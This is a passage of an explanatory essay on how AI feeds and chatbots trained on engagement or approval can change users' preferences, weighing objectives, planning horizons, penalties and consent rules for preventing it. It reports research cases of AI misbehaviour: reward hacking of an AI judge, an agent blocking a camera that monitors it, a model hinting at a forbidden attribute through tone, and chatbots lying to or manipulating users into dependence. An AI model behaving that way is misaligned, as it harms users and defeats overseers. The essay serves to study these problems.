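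$$\text{clip} \to \text{click} \qquad\qquad \text{clip} \to \text{tastes} \to \text{later clicks}$$

A path-specific objective counts the direct route and blocks the one through the viewer's tastes. When the designer scores an action, the rest of the world responds to it as usual, but the tastes take the values they would have had under some default action. In simplified form, the system maximises

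$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t, \bar{z}_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the delicate part of the world under the default and $s_t$ is everything else.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer clicks on 60% of gardening clips and 50% of outrage clips, and that seeing one outrage clip raises the chance of clicking on the next to 90%. Over two clips, outrage gets 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 clicks on average and gardening gets 1.2, so an ordinary system serves outrage. A path-specific system scores the second outrage clip at 0.5 as well, as if the viewer's tastes hadn't changed. Outrage then totals 1.0, so the system serves gardening.

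This differs from trying to keep the viewer's tastes fixed. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes. A path-specific agent scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it goes round. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it responds to changes in the world even though it has no reason to bring them about. (It has no reason to help the person out of the river either.)

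They then tested the method on a simulated feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever the feed showed them. The researchers treated tastes as delicate but let the system build loyalty, because they thought a good service could fairly earn it. They tried three defaults: the tastes that random recommendations would have produced, a simple rule for how tastes usually develop, and the tastes users started with. All three slowed the drift in tastes, with similar accuracy and no noticeable effect on loyalty.

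### The change can still happen

The drift slowed but didn't stop. Even random recommendations changed people's tastes in this simulation, and an accurate feed changed them faster because it showed the same topics more often. Similarly, if the viewer in the invented case clicks on 65% of outrage clips from the start, the path-specific system serves outrage because it best suits the viewer's present tastes, and those tastes still shift.

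Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides. But they also describe a user who would be radicalised by the content that happens to interest them most. Stability is hard to prove, although one bad outcome is enough to disprove it.

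The woman in the thirty-day example isn't stable in this sense. If her dependence is the delicate variable and her usual self is the default, the system scores the month by her original tastes. Captivation then scores 240 against 180, so the system captivates her on the first day. The method would have protected Bob, because the reward in his case comes from converting him. The woman's dependence lowers the reward, and blocking the path leaves that loss out of the score. This removes the system's only incentive to keep her well, even though it has no incentive to make her dependent.

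Whether the path-specific system has an incentive to change people therefore depends on the definition of "incentive". Farquhar and colleagues have removed the control incentive, which a system has if it could score higher by setting the delicate variable directly. The path-specific system still has an influence incentive as Carroll and colleagues define it, because their definition also covers side effects and the system's best policy makes the woman dependent.

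Nobody can observe both how a viewer turns out after seeing a clip and how the same viewer would have turned out without it, so beyond a single step the designer has to rely on a simulation or untested assumptions. Someone must also decide what counts as delicate. Loyalty may be a fair goal for a news feed, but with a companion chatbot it could be hard to distinguish from dependence.

### Holding people to their original preferences

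The simplest default is the person's present state. Carroll and colleagues study a similar objective, initial reward, which scores every later step by the preferences the person had at the start:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

This objective protects Bob if he hates conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, because every exposure then scores −100. If he is already a believer, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest by chance, the system will convert him again. This is lock-in, where the system holds a person to the preferences they had when it learned them. A therapy chatbot with this objective would keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that its user endorsed in the first week, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

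Lock-in can also stop people from discovering what they enjoy. In Carroll and colleagues' cooking game, a player who at first cares only about delivering dishes might pick up an onion and find he likes handling onions. The robot would block him from picking it up, even when using the onion would raise the game's score.

Retraining the system on newer preferences may not help, since Bob the believer will ask for more conspiracy theories. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a similar loop across a whole population. Lock-in means that one belief becomes dominant and permanent. In their mathematical model, an AI learns from its users' beliefs and the users learn from the AI, and each mistakes its own view, repeated back by the other, for independent evidence. With 100 users, the group is certain to settle on a false belief if the AI and the users give each other's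 views more than a tenth of the weight they give their own. Data from real ChatGPT conversations partly fit this. The variety of concepts in users' messages fell after some new model releases, but in other cases it rose.

Scoring by initial preferences can also push people away from those preferences. Derek, the reluctant poet, is a case Carroll and colleagues adapted from Parfit. He would end up a poet under this objective too, and would score each step of that life at −10. A system maximising real-time reward, which converts Bob, would not change Derek.

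Another of their examples is closer to everyday persuasion. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wishes he drank two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and therefore drinks two. This outcome is perfect by his original preferences, but by his new ones he scores his life at −5, down from −1 before the assistant intervened.

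### Using the preferences someone would have had without the AI

A designer can avoid some lock-in by having the system score each point in time by the preferences the person would have had then without the system. If Bob would have lost interest in conspiracy theories by the summer, the system scores his summer by the preferences of someone who has lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural shifts reward, and it resembles the path-specific objective with inaction as the default policy.

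It doesn't help Charlie, who, like Derek, would have gone on wanting the same thing without the assistant. It also handles clickbait badly. In Carroll and colleagues' example, clickbait gets a good score from a trusting reader but leaves the reader disillusioned. A reader who saw only news would have stayed trusting, so the objective keeps giving clickbait a trusting reader's score and, as with the captivating assistant, never counts the damage.

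The system also gains nothing by helping people do better than they would have without it. Left alone, Diana would stay tired on her couch and still not want to exercise, so her AI trainer never nudges her.

One problem is that none of these objectives accounts for what Derek or Diana thinks about changing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express such meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. *Constructive Alignment* proposes using them to restrict which policies the system may choose, for instance by ruling out those that create conflict between someone's short-term wants and their longer-term values.

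### How far ahead should the system plan?

Another way to remove the incentive is to shorten the planning horizon. If a feed takes twenty steps to change someone's politics, a system that counts only the rewards from the next five steps can't learn to do it for the rewards that come afterwards. Even when the change is quick, a short horizon may end before the change becomes worthwhile for the system. Bob's conversion, for example, isn't worthwhile until the third exposure.

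But a short horizon also leaves out delayed harms, such as the loss of trust caused by clickbait. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. The table shows what the best policy does in three of their examples.

| Objective | Bob, who hates conspiracy theories | Derek | A reader who trusts the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward, longer horizon | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Serves news until the last step |
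| Real-time reward, one step | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Serves clickbait |
| Initial preferences | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Serves clickbait |
| Preferences without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Serves clickbait |

The thirty-day example shows both effects of the horizon if we change one of its numbers. Suppose that once the woman is dependent, a captivating day is worth 4 to her instead of 7. A system that plans one day at a time compares 8 with 6 and captivates her at once, for a total of 8 + 29 × 4 = 124. A system that plans the whole month supports her for twenty-nine days and captivates her on the last, for a total of 29 × 6 + 8 = 182, two points more than thirty days of support would give.

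The system captivates her on the last day because the end date is fixed, as happened with the impact penalty. If it planned two days ahead and made a new plan each morning, it would always plan to support her that day and captivate her the next, which is worth 14 instead of 12, so it would keep postponing the captivation. A modest planning horizon with no end date would therefore protect her permanently, but only because the score includes the loss. With the original value of 7, captivating her at once is better for any horizon. A path-specific system would captivate her on day one even in the new version, since it scores her as if she had never become dependent.

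No planning horizon is safe in general. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which leaving someone alone earns 1 point per step, while influencing them earns −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Influence earns more in total only if the system plans six to fifteen steps ahead. Different kinds of influence can also become worthwhile at different horizons, so a designer who lengthens the horizon to discourage clickbait may give the system an incentive to encourage addiction.

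Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to combine a short horizon with foresight. They train the system only on the reward for the current step, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer can see why each step is useful. In one test, an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ended the game when a box went in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in both boxes, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in one.

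The overseer must judge each action without seeing its results. In another test, a model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, even though revealing it would have improved the model's decisions. When the researchers based approval on how those decisions turned out, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries.

In the thirty-day example, MONA would protect the woman if the overseer rated captivation more than 2 points below support. An overseer who knew about her dependence could easily do that, but one who saw only a delightful conversation would not. The MONA paper says that the method can't fix sycophancy, because a flattering reply earns its reward in a single step.

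### Optimising less hard

Many of these failures occur because the system searches for the best policy, so a designer might limit the search instead of changing the objective. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed such a system, called a quantiliser, in 2015. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a careful person might take, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. If $q$ is a tenth, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution. The average harm is therefore at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour, even for kinds of harm the designer never thought to measure.

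Repeated choices weaken this guarantee when the harm is permanent. Suppose that one in a thousand ordinary ways of running the woman's evening would make her dependent, and that these score highest. A maximiser picks one on the first day. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ has a 1% chance of picking one each day, so she has a 26% chance of becoming dependent within thirty days, compared with 3% under ordinary behaviour. The guarantee also depends on the starting distribution. If ordinary behaviour means what existing engagement feeds do, a quantiliser may not be safe at all.

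Developers of language models often use a related method, a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the one it started from. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\tilde{R}\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where $\tilde{R}$ is the proxy's score. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, takes the logarithm of how much more likely each reply has become and averages it over the new model's replies. This penalises change in the model, whereas an impact penalty concerns change in the world.

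Unlike a quantiliser, this objective sets no fixed limit on how much more likely any one reply can become. The best policy multiplies the starting odds of one reply over another by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their scores. If captivating replies start with a probability of one in a thousand and score 2 points more than supportive ones, their probability rises to about 0.7% when $\beta$ is 1, but to 96% when $\beta$ is 0.2.

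Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared this penalty with no penalty and with a newer method, gradient regularisation. They suspected that models often exploit a proxy at sharp peaks, where a small change to an answer changes its score a lot, so their method steers training towards flatter regions. The table shows results for three small models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

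| Training method | General requests, 3 billion: wins against reference replies | Maths with an AI judge, 1.5 billion: correct answers | Maths with a fixed rule, 0.5 billion: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 44.2% | 1.9% | 52.1% |
| Closeness penalty | 52.8% | 55.5% | 44.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 67.8% | 56.2% |

The closeness penalty helped a lot where the proxy was easy to fool. The model in the middle column got 37.5% of the answers right before training, and training without a penalty nearly destroyed that ability. The researchers saw unpenalised models fill their answers with brackets and made-up formatting tags, which the judge scored highly. But where a fixed rule checked the answers, the penalty held the smallest model back. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo have dropped the penalty for tasks of that kind, while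 the developers of Kimi have kept it to make training more stable.

These experiments concern summaries, general requests and arithmetic, so they are only indirect evidence about systems that aim to please people. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could fail if a proxy is wrong over a broad, flat region, though they haven't seen this happen. Flattery may be such a region, because rewording a compliment hardly changes how much people like it. There may then be no sharp peak for the method to avoid.

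Staying close to the starting model also gives little protection if that model already flatters people, as some do before any training on feedback. The average distance can also be small when the harm falls on a few users. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot behaved badly mainly with the 2% of simulated users who rewarded bad behaviour, and a large change in 2% of conversations adds only a fiftieth of its size to the average. A developer would have to measure the distance separately for those users, which requires knowing who they are.

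## Whose consent counts when the system changes the person?

A designer who can neither measure harmful change nor remove every incentive to cause it could let the system change people only with their consent. In medicine, a patient's consent allows a surgeon to cut them open or a psychiatrist to try to alter how they think. But if a change affects what the patient wants, they may agree to it beforehand and object afterwards, or the reverse, and someone has to decide which answer counts.

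### What valid consent requires

Doctors and ethicists usually name three conditions for valid consent. The patient must know what the treatment involves, its risks and the alternatives. They must have capacity, meaning they can understand this information, weigh it up and reach a decision. And they must decide without threats or undue pressure. They can also change their mind later.

For feeds, the main difficulty is meeting the first condition. A new user accepts the terms of service, but the terms don't explain how the feed will change the user's tastes, and the company probably doesn't know. Hine's *Informed Digital Consent for Use of AI Systems* proposes a stricter standard, based on how American universities teach sexual consent. Agreement would have to be affirmative, informed, specific and open to withdrawal at any time. New users would take a short course, run by an independent body,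 on how a platform's AI might affect them, much as learner drivers study the dangers of the road. Agreeing to a risk wouldn't count as agreeing to the harm. If a platform noticed that someone was becoming more polarised, it would have to tell them and invite them to reconsider.

Hine admits that this would be an enormous undertaking, since Facebook alone had 2.7 billion monthly users in 2020. A harder problem is that the invitation to reconsider would arrive after the feed had changed the user's views, and someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory may well reply that they are content.

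A user deciding whether to consent may get the information they need from the chatbot itself. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a booking assistant learned to talk users out of their trips when lying no longer worked. If a user asked a chatbot trained this way whether they were becoming dependent on it, its training would favour whichever answer pleased them, so someone other than the user would have to ask.

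Companions can make consent less free because leaving can feel like abandoning a friend, even though nobody threatens the user. Hine points to a useful standard in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, under which consent isn't free if the person can't refuse or withdraw it without detriment. The law is about personal data, but the same standard could apply to dependence. The woman in the thirty-day example has more to lose by quitting once she is dependent, so her consent would become less free after she had given it.

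Brain stimulators strain capacity, because the device can alter the judgement that the patient uses to decide about the device.

### Two patients with brain stimulators

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after receiving electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, he entered hospital in a manic state caused by the stimulation. He had delusions of grandeur and serious debts, and a mood stabiliser hadn't helped. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood and judgement returned to normal, but his movement became so poor that he couldn't leave his bed. No setting gave him both a clear mind and adequate movement, so he could live either in a nursing home, clear-minded but bedridden, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself.

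The doctors considered him competent to decide while the stimulation was off, so they went by what he wanted then. He chose the manic state and, as he wished, was legally committed to a chronic psychiatric ward.

His decision seems to have met all three conditions, unless the prospect of life in bed counts as pressure. Yet he consented to a state in which he could no longer validly consent to anything, including staying in that state. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he may have felt more authentic with the stimulator on, though he may simply have preferred walking to lying in bed. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls her suggestion speculative because it rests on her interpretation of the case, not on anything the patient said.

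Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, distinguish two ways a treatment can interfere with a patient's later decisions. It may take away the patient's capacity to decide, or it may change which option the patient picks. They argue that doctors should use the reversibility of brain stimulation to find out what a patient more authentically prefers. If the patient gives the same answer with the device on and off, the doctor can be fairly confident in it. If the answers differ, the doctor learns that the device is affecting the choice, but someone still has to decide which answer to follow.

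Nobody could do this for the woman in the thirty-day example, because her dependence can't be switched off. Feeds may be an intermediate case. A company could ask users what they want once they have spent a month away from the feed, but a month may not be long enough for their old tastes to return.

The other patient, a 33-year-old German man, wanted to be happier than his doctor thought wise. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, he had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. When his battery needed replacing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10. At 1 volt, his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts, his happiness reached 10 and his anxiety disappeared. At 5 volts, he felt almost uncontrollable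 ecstasy, and his anxiety rose to 7. They settled on 3 volts, which left him roughly normal on both scales.

The next day, the man asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that people should leave room for their moods to vary. The man gave in and went home. He soon stopped coming to his check-ups.

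He made this request at 3 volts, so he wasn't euphoric when he asked, and he knew from the day before what the higher settings felt like. Few people who choose a mood-altering product are as well informed. But he couldn't know from a brief test at 4 volts what months at that level would do to his life.

Synofzik and two co-authors, discussing the case in 2012, wrote that doctors have no duty to exceed therapeutic settings at a patient's request, and that patients don't calibrate their own pacemakers. Nautilus objects that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. The researchers' main objection was that nobody had shown that raising someone's happiness in this way was good for people, especially given what the treatment costs. They didn't claim that it is always wrong.

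In their view, a patient's consent permits treatment but doesn't oblige the doctor to provide it. A consumer app usually has nobody in the doctor's position. If a user asks for a more captivating assistant, the company has a financial reason to agree.

### Asking the person beforehand

The best reason to give authority to the answer a person gives before a change is that the change can't have produced it. Deferring to that answer protects both Bob and the woman in the thirty-day example, whose usual self values a captivating day at only 2.

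Medicine applies this idea through advance directives, in which people state what treatment they would want if they lost capacity. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. She enjoyed painting and listening to music, although she could no longer follow the books she held. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other serious illness she developed. He argued that doctors should honour it because people care about how their lives go as a whole as well as how they feel, and Margo could form a view about her whole life only while she was competent.

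Rebecca Dresser, a scholar of law and medical ethics, replied that this would sacrifice a contented woman to the opinions of someone who couldn't foresee what her life would be like. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between the two, arguing that many people with dementia still value things, rather than merely wanting them, and that carers should respect those values even when the person can no longer work out how to act on them.

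The case for following what a person said before she changed is stronger for AI than for dementia. No one profits from Margo's contentment, and dementia wasn't selected for making people content, but training a system on approval favours whatever produces approval. Suppose a user tells such a system at the start that she doesn't want to become dependent on it, even if she later asks to be. If she does later ask, her request is what we would expect if the system had gone against her wishes.

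But if the system always follows a person's earlier answer, people can't improve in ways they didn't already want. Diana, tired on her couch, would refuse exercise she would later be glad of. Someone with a phobia may refuse therapy because the phobia makes it frightening. This is another form of lock-in, in which the system preserves an earlier refusal instead of a learned reward.

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a deeper problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach you something you could not have learned any other way, and also change what you care about most. Her main example is having a first child. To choose rationally, you are supposed to compare how good each outcome would be for you. But until you have a child, you can't know what being a parent will be like, and afterwards you may judge the outcome by different values. If Paul is right, the company could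 hide nothing and still be unable to fully inform someone about a change of this kind, so the first condition of consent would fail.

The most common reply is that people make decisions under uncertainty all the time. Someone who doesn't know how much they would enjoy parenthood can look at how it has turned out for similar people, assign probabilities and choose accordingly. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has defended a version of this reply. Paul responds that people who make their most personal choices from statistics are no longer choosing from their own point of view. She suggests that they can instead decide whether they want to discover who they would become.

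This response is somewhat persuasive about parenthood but much less so about dependence. Paul accepts that people can refuse to be eaten by a shark without knowing what it's like. The woman in the thirty-day example could learn from others that people who use the captivating assistant stop enjoying everything else, which would be reason enough to refuse. Paul's argument matters more when the change would be partly good, as when a shy person considers spending a year with a companion that might make them more confident or more withdrawn.

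### Asking the person afterwards

The case for letting the later self decide is that a person who has been through a change knows what it is like, has to live with it, and may understand things they couldn't see before.

The final reward of Carroll and colleagues does this by using the person's last cognitive state, $\theta_H$, to score every step:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

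They think final reward gives a system even more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does, because the earlier selves have no say. Converting Bob becomes worthwhile only at the third exposure under real-time reward, but at the first under final reward, because he is already a believer by the time he judges it. They think this resembles training chatbots on raters' judgements, since anything in a reply that sways the rater also raises the reply's score.

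Final reward also fails in the thirty-day example. Suppose her dependent self values a day without AI at 2, a supportive day at 3 and a captivating day at 7. If the system captivates her for the whole month, her dependent self judges the month at the end and gives it 210. If the system supports her instead, her usual self judges the month and gives it 180, so the system chooses captivation.

Paul uses vampires to show that people's satisfaction after a change may prove little. Suppose all your friends have become vampires. They tell you that they love it and that you can't understand why until you become one yourself. They would say this whether becoming a vampire was wonderful or merely made people approve of being vampires.

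The philosopher Elizabeth Harman made a related argument about ordinary life in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009). A teenager who has a baby may love the child and be glad she had it then rather than ten years later. It doesn't follow that she ought to have had a baby as a teenager. She is right to be glad because she now loves that particular child, but she didn't have that reason before the child existed.

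Later approval can still be evidence, and one check is whether the person approves for reasons their earlier self would have recognised. After exercising, Diana says she has more energy, which she would presumably have wanted when she was slumped on the couch. Bob says he now knows the truth about a conspiracy, which his earlier self would have called nonsense. The check doesn't settle every case, because people sometimes learn to value things for reasons they couldn't have understood before, as when they come to appreciate a difficult piece of music. A flattering system can also easily supply reasons that sound like the person's old ones.

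### Asking what the person would want on reflection

If both selves can be wrong, a designer might instead ask what the person would want if they were better informed and had thought it through. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a man choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The man asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't get him the diamond.

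Yudkowsky's proposal for a very powerful AI extends this idea to everyone. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. He wanted to avoid giving the programmers' values permanent authority and to leave room for moral progress.

Carroll and colleagues treat this as a case of privileged reward, in which the designer picks one reward function as the correct one and scores everything by it:

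$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

They agree that nothing would be wrong with this objective if the designer picked a $\theta^*$ that led to good behaviour. Picking it is difficult. Even with the right $\theta^*$, the system may turn the person into someone else, as in Derek's case.

The result of reflection may also depend on how someone carries it out. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering a question. They favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. After choosing between two options, they often come to like the chosen one more. An idealised reflection would have to present the facts in some order and wording, and a different presentation might lead the same person to a different conclusion.

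The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that full information may not be a coherent ideal. To compare a devout life with a sceptical one properly, the idealised person would have to know what each is like from the inside, but having lived one may make it impossible to experience the other as someone who has known nothing else would. Carroll and colleagues note a related gap in their own model. It includes only the states of mind that a person could reach, so it leaves out a wiser self whom the person admires but could never become.

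Reflection also has to start from a particular version of the person. In the thirty-day example, the designer could idealise the woman's usual self or her dependent self. If both would reach the same verdict with enough information and time, that verdict deserves a lot of weight. But her dependent self already knows that she is dependent and that her usual self would disapprove, and she may still prefer her captivating days. If the two reflective verdicts differ, the designer again has to choose between the woman's preferences before and after the change.

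A more modest idealisation avoids much of this. Doctors explain the relevant facts, treat the fever or wait until the drugs wear off, and then ask the patient to decide, rather than guessing what they would decide with unlimited knowledge. An assistant could similarly tell someone the main facts and ask for a decision when they are rested. This corrects ordinary mistakes without settling disputes about values. The person can also answer the question themselves, whereas no one can check an extrapolated answer against the person it is meant to describe.

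### Giving every self a say

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) argues that someone making a choice that may change their values should take account of their past, present and future selves. Each self assigns a value to the outcome of each option, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted average. They may give more weight to selves they have more in common with.

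In the thirty-day example, the result depends entirely on the weights given to her two selves. A day without AI, with support or with captivation is worth 5, 6 or 2 by her usual self's considered values, and 2, 3 or 7 by her dependent self's values. A month of support is worth 180 to her usual self and 90 to her dependent self, while a month of captivation is worth 60 and 210. With equal weights, both months average 135. Support scores higher if her usual self has slightly more weight, and captivation scores higher if her dependent self does.

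A person deciding about her own life can set these weights as she thinks right, but an AI system deciding for her may be able to change them. Suppose each self counts in proportion to the number of days it exists. A month of support then scores 180, because her usual self is there throughout. If the system captivates her on the first day, the month scores 205, because the system has created a dependent self that approves and that gets most of the weight by existing for the other 29 days.

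The average also requires the two selves to use comparable scales. Carroll and colleagues avoid both problems with a test they call unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ passes if every self that the person could become rates it at least as highly as it rates doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

$EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score over the whole period when self $\theta$ scores every step. Each self compares the policy only with its own baseline, so there is no need to decide how many of one self's points equal one of another's, and no self can override another by lasting longer. From the policies that pass, the system must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the others.

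The table applies the test to several ways of spending the thirty days.

| Month | Usual self | Dependent self | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 150 | 60 | Baseline |
| Support every day | 180 | 90 | Passes |
| Captivation every day | 60 | 210 | Fails |
| 7 captivating days, 23 supportive | 152 | 118 | Passes |
| 8 captivating days, 22 supportive | 148 | 122 | Fails |

This test is better than final reward or any average weighted by time, because it rules out the captivating month. But it allows up to seven captivating days, even though a single one makes her permanently dependent. It compares totals, so good days can offset bad ones. By her usual self's values, each supportive day is one point better than a day without AI, and each captivating day is three points worse. Twenty-three supportive days gain 23 points, which more than offsets the 21 points lost over seven captivating days.

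Her actual enjoyment can be much lower than these totals suggest. If the seven captivating days come first, her enjoyment is 8 on the first day and 7 on each of the next six. For the remaining 23 days she is dependent and has a supportive assistant, and her enjoyment is 3 a day. Her total for the month is 119, compared with 150 if she had never used an AI. Her usual self still scores those 23 days at 6 each, because she is scoring what the assistant does, not the state she would be in. Pareto efficiency doesn't help either. Replacing a supportive day with a captivating one takes four points from her usual self and gives four to her dependent self, so the test ranks neither a month of support nor a month with seven captivating days above the other.

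One fix would be to apply the test to each day separately. Her usual self would then veto every captivating day, since 2 is less than 5. But a daily test would also forbid a course of physiotherapy that hurts at first, even if every self thought it worthwhile overall.

A better fix may be to let each self put a value on becoming someone else, a preference Carroll and colleagues suggest adding to their model. With one captivating day and 29 supportive ones, her usual self's total is 176. If she subtracted more than 26 points for becoming dependent, the total would fall below 150 and the test would never allow the change. Someone would have to ask her for that number while she was still her usual self.

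According to Carroll and colleagues, the test's main weakness is that it is too cautious. Doing nothing always passes, and often no other action does. Bob's original self vetoes every exposure to conspiracy theories, as most people would want, but Diana's case has the same structure, so her tired self vetoes the exercise. Even a change that every self would welcome becomes harder to approve as the system gets more powerful, because the system can create more possible selves and has to satisfy more of them. For example, if it could make someone distrust machines so much that they would rate any help as worse than none, that hypothetical self could veto help for the real person.

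Carroll and colleagues reply that when no policy except inaction passes, the designer should consider whether to build the system at all. That advice is reasonable for a feed that can gain only by changing its viewers, but less convincing for a therapy chatbot, whose users want to change and may have an unwell self who objects. They also assume that the designer knows how every possible self would score every outcome, which leaves open whether a system could predict those scores.

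They conclude that a designer must either act only when the benefit is unambiguous or make difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help their friends change in acceptable ways without a theory of which self has authority, and an AI system may be able to do so too. However, a friend usually isn't rewarded every time the other person approves, as an AI system trained on approval is.

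### Legal limits that don't depend on consent

The law can forbid some kinds of influence even when the user consents. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It contains no general exception for users who consent. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an opinion piece about an earlier draft, criticised its focus on subliminal techniques and asked lawmakers to count lost time and lost autonomy as harms. The final text covers more techniques but doesn't name either harm, so it may not cover a feed that takes up years of someone's evenings. China's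 rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or induce dependence, and required companion services to let users leave easily. A ban on design goals protects even users who would agree to become dependent, but it may not cover a system that learned from its reward to create dependence without anyone designing it to.

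## Can a system predict what someone would consent to?

Rules such as unambiguous desirability assume that the designer already knows how a person would judge a change, but in practice a system has to find this out. It can ask the person, infer their wishes from how they have arranged their life, or simulate them with a model trained on their data. None of these methods settles whether the person's earlier or later self should be the one to judge.

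### Asking before a doubtful change

An assistant that asked permission for every possible side effect would be too tiresome to use. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes how a system can choose a few questions worth asking.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet, and slower routes involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot knows it may change some features of the room and must leave others alone, but it is unsure about the carpet, the boxes and the doors. It treats every feature it is unsure about as forbidden until the user gives permission.

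The robot first works out which uncertain features matter. It plans as though it were allowed to change all of them, and the best route dirties the carpet. It plans again with the carpet forbidden, and the best route now moves a box and opens a door. It keeps forbidding combinations of features until the best plans involve no new ones. Another box and another door never appear in any best plan, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

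Suppose that the robot may interrupt the user only once, to ask about at most $k$ features. Let $q$ be the features it asks about and $c$ the features the user would really allow it to change. After the answer, the robot may change only features that are in both sets, and $u(q, c)$ is the value of its best plan. The maximum regret of asking about $q$ is

$$\text{MR}(q) = \max_{q',\,c}\big[u(q', c) - u(q, c)\big]$$

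where $q'$ is any other set of $k$ features it could have asked about. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose an assistant is meant to help someone sleep longer and can ask about only one change. Muting a group chat in the evening would be worth 10 points, and moving dinner earlier would be worth 8. If the assistant asks about the chat, the worst case is that the person refuses but would have agreed to an earlier dinner, which loses 8 points. If it asks about dinner, the worst case is that the person refuses but would have agreed to mute the chat, which loses 10. The assistant therefore asks about the chat, because the worst-case loss is smaller.

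Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms, each with ten randomly placed carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. Its advantage over a greedier method was largest when ten carpets mattered and the robot could ask about four of them. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the same researchers later studied robots that have no plan known to be safe. Their method found nearly optimal questions with much less computation than a method guaranteed to find the best ones.

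This approach would protect the woman in the thirty-day example if her independence were on the list of uncertain features. The system would support her by default. Because captivation adds 31 points of enjoyment, the system would have a reason to ask her about it, and her usual self would refuse. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot can predict every consequence of its actions. A system that didn't know that one captivating day causes dependence, or didn't have independence on its list, would never ask her.

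### Inferring wishes from how people have left things

A system can infer some of what a person would consent to from their surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, consider a robot that enters a room where someone has been living and finds a fragile vase unbroken in the middle. Someone who didn't care about the vase would probably have walked into it by now, so its survival is evidence that the occupant wants it intact.

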